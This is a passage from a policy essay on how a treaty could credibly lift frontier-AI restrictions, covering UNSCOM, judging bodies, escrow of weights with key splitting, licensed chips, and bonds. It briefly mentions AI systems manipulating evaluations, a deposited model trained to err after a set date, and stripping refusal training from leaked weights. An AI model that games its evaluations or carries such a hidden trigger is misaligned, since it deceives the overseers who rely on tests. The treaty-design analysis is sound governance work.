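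Madeleine Albright, a later Secretary of State, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. In *Policy Speech on Iraq* (1997), she said that Iraq had to prove its peaceful intentions by complying with every relevant resolution, and that the evidence was overwhelming that Saddam's intentions "will never be peaceful". Iraq's ambassador protested the next day, in *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, that this contradicted paragraph 22. He had a strong case on the ban on Iraqi exports, because that paragraph mentions disarmament and compensation but not peaceful intentions, though Albright's position fits paragraph 21 much better.

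In her speech, she also gave the competing explanation for the delay, that Iraqi leaders had blocked inspections, hidden documents and falsified evidence from the start. By the time she spoke, the Security Council had kept the sanctions through 36 successive reviews. Major facts about the biological weapons program came out only after the official who had directed much of the deception defected in 1995. In 1997, UNSCOM still could not account for all of Iraq's missiles, and its chairman thought it highly likely that Iraq had kept some ready for use. On this view, the Council never had to decide whether to honor its promise because Iraq never showed that it had met the condition.

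American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The inspectors' doubts were still reasonable, because Iraq had destroyed the weapons without supervision and could not easily prove that they were gone.

Iraq's obstruction and the American aims probably reinforced each other. If Saddam expected the sanctions to last as long as he stayed in power, cooperating would have exposed his secrets for little reward. Each obstruction, in turn, gave the United States another reason to refuse relief. In a typical exchange in November 1997, Iraq barred American inspectors, and its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, suggested that the Pentagon and the CIA were the true users of UNSCOM's work, as Democracy Now!'s *Iraq Bars U.S. Inspectors from Taking Part in UNSCOM* (1997) reported. President Clinton (1997), in his *Statement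 on the United Nations Security Council Resolution on Iraq*, called compliance Iraq's "one simple way out". Two days later, he said Saddam had ensured that the sanctions would remain "until the end of time or as long as he lasts", as quoted in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Iraq Sanctions*.

Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM in October 1998, and American officials admitted the following January that they had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence. The Council lifted most of the sanctions in May 2003, after the invasion removed Saddam from power.

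Suppose paragraph 22 had instead ended the export ban 30 days after the inspectors certified disarmament, unless the Council voted to keep it. The United States would then have needed nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France or Russia. Iraq would have had more reason to cooperate, although Saddam might have hidden his weapons anyway. The inspectors would have come under much more pressure, because their report would have decided the outcome. The United States might never have agreed to the resolution in that form.

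### Candidates in late 2026

No existing body is ready to judge a sunset on frontier AI restrictions. The job requires access to the systems, a mandate to make binding findings, and independence from the incumbents, and each candidate lacks at least one of these.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from many countries and serve in a personal capacity, so restricted states could trust it more readily than a body run by the leading AI states. But its mandate is to summarize existing research for governments without prescribing policy. It cannot require a company to hand over a model, and its findings have no legal effect. It would therefore be better suited to advising on what to test than to judging the results.

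National institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation have technical staff and have tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers, but they answer to their own governments. The American center belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on chips. China would hardly accept its finding that Chinese developers must keep waiting, and Washington would be just as suspicious of a Chinese institute's finding that the wait was over. Joint tests by institutes from both sides would be more credible, provided each could see the other's raw results.

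Embedded evaluators such as METR may get the best access. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei's proposal would have them check safety procedures, report incidents as they happen and assess how models behave. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, while Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators is voluntary. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI shows that a company can also limit what its evaluators publish.

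Even with better contracts, evaluators inside companies would have only part of the information a treaty requires. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that these evaluators can help within a laboratory but do not tell Washington whether Beijing is complying, or Beijing whether an American laboratory has continued in secret. Evaluators would be more useful for checking a leader's claim to have found a new danger. A treaty body could take sworn evidence from them if the treaty overrode their confidentiality agreements.

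### Capture, secret data and political choices

Incumbents could capture the body without bribery, because most people who understand frontier systems have worked for the companies that build them, or may hope to, and could come to share their colleagues' view of what is safe. The parties could limit members to a single term, bar them from working for incumbents for several years afterwards and pay them enough to compensate for that restriction. Restricted states could also train their own specialists before the sunset. These measures would reduce the problem, though a body with no one from the leading laboratories might lack the expertise to judge frontier systems.

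UNSCOM shows a less obvious kind of capture, in which a body that borrows its staff and intelligence from governments may end up serving their purposes, even if its leaders don't intend it to. A permanent staff would be safer but expensive.

Incumbents also hold much of the data. Besides counting missing records against whoever withholds them, the treaty could require a leader that wants an extension to show evidence of danger. Leaders would then have a reason to reveal that evidence, but they could still hide reassuring results about their own systems, which the body would have to uncover through its own tests and interviews.

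Critics could also object that experts have no right to decide how much risk a society should accept. Some countries might accept a small chance of disaster for faster economic growth, and no experiment can show that they are wrong. Governments could therefore set the acceptable level of risk themselves when they sign and let the body decide whether a system meets it, much as some governments set an inflation target and leave interest rates to the central bank. Dividing the work this way is better suited to a monitor's error rate than to the effects of AI on jobs or the balance of power. Rogoff warns that the public has come to expect central banks to take on a very wide range of tasks, some far beyond their powers. An AI body with a similarly broad mandate would soon be making political decisions, which leaders could more easily justify ignoring.

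### An extension for emergencies

A test fixed years in advance will miss some dangers. Rogoff describes a similar problem with strict monetary rules. He says later research addressed it with an escape clause that takes effect when a shock exceeds a specified size, and he thinks central banks made the 2008 recession deeper and longer by failing to use such a clause quickly. But if a government can invoke the clause whenever it likes, it will again be tempted to break its promise.

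For an AI cap, the clause could allow one 90-day extension, renewable once, for a total of 180 days. A request would freeze the cap for 14 days while the body examined the evidence. If the body did not approve the request in that time, the cap would rise. The parties could also define in advance what counts as an emergency. Wagman suggests several early warning signs that could trigger a slowdown, including rapid growth in the AI research that systems do on their own and increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations. The list should leave some room for unforeseen dangers, but a leader citing an unlisted danger could be required to win more of the body's votes.

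The time limit would also help separate sincere leaders from opportunistic ones. Suppose an opportunistic leader would gain 100 units from a five-year delay, spread evenly over the period. A 180-day extension is then worth about 10. If the body wrongly approves a fifth of the requests that have no safety basis, the leader expects to gain 2 by asking. Even if it loses only 5 units' worth of cooperation by making a lawful request, asking leaves it worse off. But a leader that needs six months to fix a dangerous flaw might secure most of a safety benefit of 100 in that time.

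This reasoning fails if the private gains come early, for example if the leader is about to build a system that can speed up its own research. It also fails if the danger will take years to fix. The body could then keep the cap from rising for only 180 days, after which the leaders would need the restricted states' agreement to extend the delay. Scher and colleagues would probably find that intolerable, but an emergency clause with no limit would give leaders another way to keep the cap indefinitely.

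## Holding model weights and computing power in escrow

A ruling that the cap may rise does little for restricted states if a leader can accept it and then refuse to sell them chips or share its best model. Escrow takes such assets out of the leader's hands at the start, placing them with a third party or under shared technical control until the agreed terms are met. Companies that depend on another firm's software sometimes insist on a similar arrangement, in which the supplier leaves a copy of its source code with an agent, who hands it over if the supplier goes out of business.

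In the running example, the leader has an even chance of gaining 100 by stalling, at a cost of 20. Suppose 70 of the 100 comes from having the only frontier model, and the leader has deposited the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves). If the holders release the weights on the promised date, the leader can still delay lifting the cap, but doing so no longer keeps the model from others. G falls from 100 to 30. An even chance of gaining 30 is worth 15, which is less than the cost of 20, so the leader lifts the limits. If the deposit is itself what was promised, such as permission to exceed the cap, escrow lowers q instead, because the leader can no longer prevent delivery.

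Patell and Guest discuss another use of escrow, in which a state gets its assets back if it keeps its promise and forfeits them if it doesn't. That is a bond, which raises F. They consider escrow promising but well outside the usual tools of foreign policy.

### What a leader could deposit

| Deposit | What restricted states get on release | How a leader could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The use of a finished model | Deposit an old or weakened model |
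| Chips in a third country | Hardware for running or training models | Withhold software, spare parts or operating licenses |
| Guaranteed computing time | Hours on the leader's machines | Refuse access when the time comes |
| Licenses to exceed the cap | Permission to train larger models | Block the sale of the chips they would need |

Computing time is the weakest deposit because nobody can store it. The leader can only promise future hours on machines it still owns, and that promise is more credible if the machines are in a neutral country.

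Of the things that could be held in escrow, licenses come closest to working like a sunset. Suppose every large AI chip blocked training runs above 10^24 FLOP until it received a signed license raising the limit. The parties could sign that license on the day they signed the treaty and place it in escrow. The holders would release it once the independent body found that the condition had been met, so no leader could block the increase by refusing to sign. Chips like this don't exist yet, though it is already possible to lock a file so that nobody can open it alone.

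### Splitting a key

A model's weights are a file, perhaps a terabyte or more in size. Once the leader encrypts the file, copies can be stored almost anywhere, and only the key needs guarding. But whoever has the key controls the deposit, so the parties would want to divide the key. The standard method is Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Take a case where any two holders can recover a secret number, 5. Draw a line that has height 5 at zero, such as y = 5 + 3x. One holder gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 8, another gets 11 (the height at x = 2), and a third gets 14. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the 5. One holder alone has a single point, and lines through that point can reach any height at zero. To require four holders, use a cubic curve instead:

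f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³

Here s is the key, the other coefficients are random, and holder i receives the share f(i). Any four shares determine the curve, and therefore the key, but three are compatible with every possible key. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so three shares reveal nothing about the key.

Time-lock encryption is meant to work without escrow holders. Ronald Rivest, Shamir and David Wagner proposed a version in 1996 in which recovering the key requires a long calculation. The solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number n, and repeats this on each remainder for a total of t squarings. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a thousand computers finish no sooner than one. At 10 million squarings a second, a five-year lock would need a t of about 1.6 × 10^15.

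It is hard to set how long a time-lock puzzle will last without knowing how fast future computers will be. In 1999, Rivest set a puzzle that he expected to take about 35 years. A programmer solved it in 2019, after running an ordinary processor for about three and a half years. Newer time locks depend on a network of organizations that publish a new value at fixed times. These locks open much closer to the intended date, but they are another form of key sharing, since enough of the organizations acting together could open a file early.

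A time lock also opens whether or not the danger has passed. It suits a fixed expiry date, but a leader that found a real danger the week before that date could not stop the lock from opening.

### Seven shares, any four

Suppose the treaty splits the key into seven shares, any four of which recover it. The leaders hold two shares, the restricted states hold two, and three neutral parties hold one each. The restricted states need shares from two neutral parties to obtain release. The leaders can block release if two neutral parties withhold their shares, since the restricted states would then have only three. The neutral parties can't open the file by themselves. The restricted states could still obtain release if the leaders destroyed their own shares, but if a neutral party lost its share, they would need both of the others.

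Requiring more shares to open the file makes early release harder but stalling easier. Suppose each neutral party independently has a 0.3 chance of helping the leaders withhold the key without good reason, and a 0.1 chance of helping the restricted states open the file too soon.

| Shares required | Neutral holders needed for release | Chance that the leaders can block | Chance of early release |
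|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 4 of 7 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 0.66 | 0.001 |

Four of seven is the sensible choice, but it does not quite deter stalling. The leaders still have a 0.22 chance of keeping the model from others, so G is about 45 (30 plus 0.22 × 70) rather than 30. That makes stalling worth about 23, which is more than 20. More reliable neutral parties would solve this. If each had only a 0.2 chance of siding with the leaders, stalling would be worth about 19.

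The parties could also create an eighth share, time-locked until the sunset date. Before then, early release would still take four of the original seven shares. Afterwards, the restricted states would need only one neutral holder to agree, and stalling would be worth about 16. The drawback is that a leader with real evidence of danger would have to convince all three neutral holders to withhold their shares.

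These figures apply only if the neutral parties act independently. If all three relied on the same leader for their defense or their chips, one threat could sway all three.

### Chips that need permission to run

Controlling chips is harder than locking a file, because the owner has physical possession of them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that an owner could block a "stop" signal from reaching a chip. The reliable alternative is an operating license, a signed digital permission that expires. The issuer switches the chip off by declining to renew the license.

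*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip with thousands of small security circuits scattered across it, each controlling a simple but essential operation. A circuit generates a random number and sends it to the authorizer, who returns a signed license valid only for that number. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the operations they control.

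Existing chips may be able to support cruder licenses through their built-in software. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), such a license could cover a fixed amount of computation or time, and staff could deliver it on a physical drive to a data center with no internet connection. But each chip would need a private key to identify itself, and it's unclear whether current chips could protect that key from someone who took them apart. Renewal can also depend on reporting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that regularly send out certificates of their work and lose some functions if no confirmation arrives.

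The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It puts an AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that handles everything going to or from the chip. The second processor can count the computation behind a model, encrypt the results and block operations that break a rule. If anyone tampers with the box, a separate mechanism wipes its secret keys. Petrie and Aarne's design would also let a developer encrypt weights so that only certain other boxes could decrypt them. A restricted state could then use the model privately on its own machines, and the leader couldn't take it back. But the state couldn't copy the weights, retrain the model or remove its safeguards.

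FlexHEGs would not replace escrow agents. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a rule that would stop a developer's chips from running a new model until other states had received it. They conclude that the rule would be hard to implement without a trusted third party acting much like an escrow agent. They think governments are more likely to enforce sharing by ordinary means, perhaps in return for a market price.

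### Who signs

Aarne and Petrie also describe a mutual veto, in which each bloc can disable much of the others' AI computing power by refusing to renew licenses. The veto, which they don't expect states to use regularly, is meant to give lagging states leverage to make the leaders slow down or share technology. Restricted states could then keep some of the bargaining power they would otherwise lose by signing. Finke mentions a similar scenario, in which the parties hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, but assumes, more pessimistically, that they don't.

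The effect depends on which governments must sign a chip's license. If a signature from any one of several governments is enough, no single leader can shut down a restricted state's chips. If all of them must sign, any one government can shut the chips down by refusing, which gives each a reverse veto through the hardware.

Changes to the cap raise the same problem. In the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie suggest, all the approving states must sign any change to the rules on the chips. Each version lasts for a limited time, such as three months, and a majority can extend it if the states can't agree on a new one. This prevents one state from shutting everything down by refusing to sign. But it also means that a majority can extend a cap while a single leader blocks any increase.

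A signed update in escrow would get around that veto if the parties gave it a higher version number than any update they might install before the sunset. To stop owners from returning to looser rules, the chips would reject any version older than the one they were running. The parties would also need to stop a leader from using its majority to let the new rules lapse three months later.

Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. This would protect restricted states against a leader that kept finding reasons to tighten the cap, but it would also prevent the parties from responding to new dangers or forcing owners to install security fixes.

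A worse failure could occur if one approving state secretly broke the locks on its own chips. If chips needed every approving state's signature to keep running, that state could refuse to sign for the others and have the only working AI industry. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply overlapping parts of the security system, so that neither has to trust the other's components.

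### What exists and what is only a design

Encryption and secret sharing are mature and in everyday use, but the hardware is much less advanced. Chipmakers sell confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, and researchers have used it to prototype tests in which neither the model's owner nor the tester sees the other's secrets. As of April 2025, however, the versions for AI chips did not yet cover jobs spread across several chips, according to Petrie and colleagues.

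Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded the readiness of technologies that a halt might need. They gave the lowest grade, for technologies without working prototypes, to controls built into chips and to models that run only on particular hardware. They gave a medium grade to security for model weights and the highest grade to controls on whole data centers, such as switches that cut off their chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, are more optimistic about building a global "pause button" for AI training, but also accept that some of the hardware is not ready to deploy.

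*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If work began when a treaty took effect, a five-year cap would expire before most chips could accept the update meant to raise it. A treaty signed in the next few years would therefore have to rely mainly on encrypted files, locked buildings, cameras and inspectors.

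### From deposit to use

A deposit can fail at each step between the leader handing it over and a restricted state using it. First, the restricted states have to know that the file is the leader's real model. A digital fingerprint proves that the file hasn't changed since the deposit, but not that it was the right file. To check that, inspectors could put the same questions, chosen in secret by the restricted states, to the deposited copy and to the model the leader's customers use, and compare the answers.

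A false deposit might still pass inspection, for example if the leader had trained it to make subtle errors only after a certain date. One remedy is to make the leader depend on the deposit by requiring it to serve some of its own customers from the escrowed copy on days that inspectors pick at random. This works less well for a model that the leader uses only internally and never mentions. Finding such a model would require access to training records, which flexHEG chips would produce automatically but today's inspectors would have to demand. The deposit should also include the software needed to run the model, since the weights are of little use without it.

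The leader also has to keep the deposit up to date. If the escrowed model is so old that releasing it removes only 20 of the leader's 100 units of gain, G is still 80 and stalling is worth 40. The deposit ages more slowly under an equal cap, because nobody may train larger models, but in a two-tier regime the leaders keep building, and a copy from the day of signing could be almost worthless by the sunset. The treaty could require a new deposit within 30 days of a leader starting to use a better model. If the leader missed the deadline, the holders would release the previous deposit immediately, so the leader would lose more by neglecting the deposit than by updating it.

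Storage brings the risk of theft. If five sites held readable copies and each had a 2 percent chance of a theft every year, the chance of at least one theft in five years would be about 40 percent. If the copies were encrypted, a thief would also need four key shares. The key is most at risk when it is created and when it is used, because a single machine may then hold all of it. Cryptographers have developed ways for holders to create their shares jointly, so that no machine ever has the whole key, and to replace the shares at intervals. A thief who stole two shares this year and two more after the replacement could not use them together to rebuild the key.

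Secret sharing gives no protection if the holders conspire, because two neutral parties and the restricted states can together open the file at any time. The treaty could require each holder to keep its share in a device that records every use and is watched by inspectors from both sides. When release is due, a holder is more likely to withhold its share than to conspire, because a neutral government under pressure from a leader may find reasons not to act. A ten-day deadline for handing over shares would at least make a refusal public.

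A deposit of model weights should come with a deposit of computing power, because whoever receives the weights needs chips to run the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a joint AI project could transfer its weights securely to licensed companies or public agencies in each participating country. But many countries have few chips. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) puts the United States' share of global AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5, which leaves about 5 percent for everyone else. A leader could therefore release its weights as promised and then make them nearly useless by refusing to sell chips.

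The chips could be kept in a neutral country, but its government might seize them. It would gain less if the chips needed short-term licenses to run. Suppose the host seized 10,000 H100s, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 30 days they could complete a training run of about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap in the MIRI draft treaty. Licenses would have to expire in less than three days to keep the host below the cap of 10^24. Licenses for a fixed amount of computation would be safer, because the parties could set the amount directly. However, a leader that issues the licenses can make the chips useless to everyone by withholding them, so the power to sign licenses needs to be shared in the same way as the key.

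### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The closest physical precedent is a reserve of reactor fuel that the IAEA owns at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which is suitable for power stations but not for bombs. That is enough for one large reactor to power a big city for about three years. The IAEA's board approved the reserve in 2010, and the last of the uranium arrived in December 2019. Governments and a private foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, contributed about $150 million.

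The bank is for states whose suppliers cut them off for reasons such as a political dispute. A state may buy from it on three conditions:

- its supply of fuel has failed and it can't get more on the market, from another state or in any other way;
- the IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and no question about its compliance with inspections is before the agency's board;
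- it has a comprehensive inspection agreement with the IAEA in force.

The buyer pays the market price, which lets the agency restock.

Several of the bank's features would suit an AI escrow. The IAEA owns the uranium outright, the criteria were fixed before anyone needed them, and the host is not one of the main suppliers that customers worry about. But Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA had to negotiate transit through neighboring countries, including Russia, which is itself a major supplier. The compliance condition also leaves room for stalling, because a supplier that wanted to keep a customer from the bank could raise a question with the board about the customer's nuclear program. A clause that denied escrowed AI to any state "under investigation" would have the same weakness.

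No state is known to have drawn on the bank. Its existence may have discouraged suppliers from cutting off customers, or the ordinary market may have worked well enough. Nobody has seen whether the agency would release fuel over a powerful government's objections, which is what restricted states would most want to know. Uranium is also easier to hold in escrow than AI because it remains useful for decades and can't be copied.

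### Spreading the danger

People who support a cap because they fear misuse may object that escrow would give more people access to a dangerous model. Barnett and colleagues warn that the spread of models could make control impossible, and most of the plans they reviewed depend on limiting access. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would fit on 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, fewer than the 16 at which the MIRI draft requires monitoring.

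FlexHEGs would reduce this risk less than they reduce cheating on a cap. Training a forbidden model takes thousands of chips, but Aarne and Petrie think a thief may need to break into only one device to extract a finished model. They propose closely testing about one in a thousand new devices. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices at the factory, the tests would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one, compared with 0.1 percent if only one device had been altered.

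The objection is weaker before release than after. An encrypted file with a divided key adds little to the risk of theft, because the leader already has readable copies on many machines. Once the holders have released the weights, nobody can recall them. Petrie and colleagues make a related point about permanently approving a model for use, since its dangers may become clear only long after people start using it. Showing that it is safe to raise the cap also doesn't prove that it is safe for 12 more governments to hold a particular model. The independent body would have to judge that separately, and a leader could dispute that judgment too.

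The parties could reduce the danger by depositing something less sensitive than model weights. Restricted states could receive the right to use the model on machines in a neutral country, where staff could watch for misuse, although the host could also cut them off. Chips and licenses wouldn't give a state a finished model, though it could later use them to build one. For the most dangerous models, these options are better deposits than weights.

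### Using a model and being free to build one

The uranium bank offers states fuel but not enrichment plants. Some developing countries feared it would become a reason to deny them enrichment technology, and the final terms didn't require a buyer to give up its right to enrich. An AI escrow could cause a similar dispute if a leader released a good model and then argued that the restricted states had received what they wanted, so the cap no longer needed to be lifted.

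That would be nearly true for some states. A government that wants AI for its hospitals and schools may not care who trained the model. Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current AI applications throughout their proposed halt, so such a state might not need a sunset. But a state that wants its own AI industry would gain much less. If the weights came locked inside flexHEG devices, the state couldn't modify them, and the leader would decide what the next model could do.

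Weights in escrow can still change a restricted state's decision to sign. In the running example, the state refuses because an even chance of gaining 80 doesn't make up for the 50 it loses by waiting. Suppose that 30 of the 80 come from using a frontier model and 50 from building its own. If the holders release the weights on time whatever happens to the cap, the expected gain rises from 40 to 55, and signing leaves the state 5 better off. If the deposited model were so outdated that it was worth only 10, the expected gain would be 45, and the state would refuse again.

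To secure the restricted states' freedom to develop AI, an escrow would have to hold licenses to exceed the cap and the chips needed to use them. The states would still lack experience, which cannot be held in escrow, and researchers who have never trained a large model will not catch up on the day the cap rises. Until then, the agreement could let these researchers train models up to the cap and work in the leaders' laboratories, so that the states would have people able to use the licenses when they arrived.

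## Bonds, hostages and penalties for stalling

Escrow gives the restricted states something on the promised date, whereas a bond raises F, the expected forfeit, by taking something from a leader that stalls.

Rulers once gave hostages for the same purpose. A king who sent his son to live at a rival's court could credibly promise peace, because breaking the promise would endanger the boy. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed such hostages in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and argued that being open to punishment can be an advantage. For example, a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, since few people would otherwise lend it money. Great powers are very hard to sue, so their promises are less credible.

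*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) applied the idea of hostages to trade between companies. A good hostage is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder. Williamson reasons that a king who loves two daughters equally should offer the plainer one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

A cash bond is worth as much to the holder as to the giver. If the restricted states would receive a forfeited bond, they would gain from a finding that the leader had stalled, whether or not it was true. The parties could instead send the money to a cause with no stake in the dispute, such as vaccination, but then the restricted states would get nothing for their extra wait. A reasonable compromise is to compensate them for their losses from the delay and send the rest elsewhere.

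### How large a bond has to be

Let B be the size of the bond and p the chance that a leader who stalls will forfeit it. The expected forfeit F is then pB, and honoring the promise pays when

pB ≥ q(G + S) − R

In the running example (q = 0.5, G = 100, S = 0, R = 20), the right-hand side is 30. The bond has to be 50 if p is 0.6, and 300 if p is only 0.1.

In these figures p and q are separate, but the same body might decide both whether the limits continue and whether the leader has broken its promise. Suppose the leader keeps the bond if it wins its case and forfeits it if it loses, so that p = 1 − q. With q at 0.5, the bond has to be 60. If the leader has enough influence over the body to raise q to 0.8, the bond has to be 300. A bond is therefore a poor substitute for a fair judge, and the parties would do better to have a separate tribunal decide whether the bond is forfeited.

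Posting a bond costs an honest leader fairly little if the holder invests the money and pays the leader the income. If an honest leader has a 5 percent risk of losing a bond of 50 by mistake, its expected loss is 2.5, compared with 30 for a leader that plans to stall. The restricted states can therefore learn something about a leader's plans from its willingness to post the bond, though those plans may change before the sunset date.

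Nobody has measured G, but company revenues give a rough idea of the scale. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both figures are unaudited and rest on unnamed sources. Nvidia itself reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to 26 July, also unaudited.

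Suppose new competitors would take a fifth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, and stalling would delay that by four years. The two companies would keep an extra $27 billion a year, or $108 billion in total. One unit in the running example would then be worth roughly $1 billion, and the bond would be about $50 billion, or 37 percent of the companies' annualized revenue. A large government could afford this. But the estimate is very uncertain, because revenue overstates profit and leaves out any military advantage.

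If G tripled to 300 before the sunset, the bond would have to be about $217 billion. The parties could require yearly top-ups in line with AI revenue and treat a missed payment as a breach. The leader could instead deposit shares in its AI companies, whose price would tend to rise with the profits investors expected from delay.

If taxpayers fund the bond while companies profit from delay, the companies will still lobby for delay. A government could therefore charge the companies for the bond in proportion to their revenue.

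### What to pledge

| Pledge | Holder's temptation to seize it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or securities | High, unless forfeits go elsewhere | May be small beside the gains from AI |
| Chips located abroad | High, because the host could use them | Lose value quickly |
| Access to the restricted states' markets | Low, because their own users would suffer | Users come to depend on the leader's products |
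| Supply of critical inputs | Low, because the supplier would lose sales | Few states control such inputs |

Chips are a worse pledge than they look because they lose value over time. If they lose 30 percent each year, a deposit worth 50 at signing is worth about 8 after five years, so the leader would have to keep replacing the chips to maintain the deposit's value.

Market access can serve as a bond without a deposit. The restricted states let the leader's companies sell to them and can withdraw permission if the leader stalls. The value of that access grows with the AI market, so it keeps pace with G better than cash does. However, a government whose hospitals run on an American model would hesitate to ban it, and many restricted states are too small for the loss of their business to matter much to the leader.

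Cutting off critical inputs could hurt a leader more. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, so a treaty could require the Netherlands to stop deliveries and repairs if a leader stalled. But the Netherlands depends on the United States for its defense, so it might not enforce the rule against it. China was able to put pressure on the United States in 2025, when its limits on rare-earth exports helped bring about a trade truce. But if China and the United States are both leaders, they may want the delay equally, and then neither would punish the other for it.

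### Deposits in climate agreements

Economists have studied similar deposits as a way to make states keep promises to cut emissions. Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, propose that every country pay a deposit before it acts and get it back once it has done its share. If any country refuses to pay, all the deposits are refunded and there is no agreement.

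The deposit must exceed what a country saves by not contributing. Suppose three countries are each asked to contribute 20 units of effort. Each unit costs the contributor 1 and benefits every country, including the contributor, by 0.5. If all three contribute, each pays 20 and receives 30. But a country gets back only 10 from its own effort, so it saves 10 by holding back, whatever the others do. A deposit slightly above 10 makes contributing the better choice. In general, the deposit must exceed (a − b)c, where c is the contribution, a the cost of each unit and b its benefit to the contributor.

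*Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, a 2007 working paper by the same authors, explains why deposits suit states with no common authority. The holder doesn't have to collect a fine and only has to resist demands to repay a forfeited deposit. The burden of proof can also fall on the country that paid the deposit. In an AI agreement, the leader would have to show that it had lifted the limits, so the restricted states wouldn't have to prove that it hadn't.

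Gerber and Wichardt also note that a country must be able to afford the deposit and the contribution together, so an ambitious target may fail for lack of money. They propose moving in steps, returning the deposit after each one and collecting it again for the next. An AI cap that rose in stages could likewise use a smaller bond, but the leader could refuse at any stage.

The rule that everyone must join has a different weakness. In *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler (2021) doubt that the other countries would give up on a treaty if one stayed out, because they would do better to go ahead without that country. When the United States announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement, almost all the others stayed. The threat to give up is more believable in an AI agreement with two leaders, since a cap that bound only one of them might not last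 long anyway.

In their alternative, countries pay into a fund at the start, and the fund pays part of the money back each year in proportion to how much each has cut its emissions. A country that does half its share still gets some money back, and one that leaves loses its claim on future payments. Their illustration divides the world into 12 regions and needs a fund of $2.64 trillion. The paper gives this as 0.326 percent of world output in 2015, but its yearly figures imply an output of about $81 trillion, which makes the share about 3.3 percent. A fund of this size would close only about half the gap between what the regions would do alone and what would be best for the world.

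Deposits may also help at the end of an agreement, when reputation is a weak incentive. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) models games with a known last round and finds that accumulated deposits can sustain cooperation to the end if the game is long enough. A leader could similarly add to its bond each year, so that it had the most at stake on the sunset date. In an example with eight players and ten rounds, the others can keep cooperating after one defects, but this leniency requires a larger final stake. This would matter for AI because the other states might still want to keep some limits on one another if one leader stalled.

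### Laboratory tests

Researchers have tested deposits in experiments where people play for small sums. Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, let participants decide whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit, then how much to contribute. When the agreement required everyone to join, groups achieved nearly all the possible gains. When it required only some to join, deposits were far less effective and sometimes made things worse.

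Other experiments suggest that getting everyone to join matters as much as punishing those who break the rules. In *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, participants could avoid contributing by staying out of an agreement or by joining and breaking it. Penalties for breaking it improved compliance only when there were also penalties for staying out. McEvoy (2008) found that people contributed less to the common good when members had to pay for enforcement, but more when everyone had to join.

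The evidence on small deposits is mixed. *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017), a later experiment, found that even deposits too small to deter cheating helped people coordinate, and that the scheme still worked when the benefits of cooperation were uncertain. But *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reviewed three earlier studies of weak penalties, and only one of them found that contributions rose significantly.

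Del Ponte and colleagues' own experiment shows that a penalty can work as designed and still achieve nothing. The 371 participants, from the National University of Singapore, played in groups of three. In each of 18 rounds, a participant chose to produce between 0 and 40 units and earned 12 for each one, but lost the round's earnings if a disaster struck. The chance of disaster was (Q/100)², where Q was the group's total production. A group does best if each member produces about 19 units, which makes the risk of disaster one in three. Selfish participants who expected the others to be selfish too would each produce about 26, raising the risk to 60 percent.

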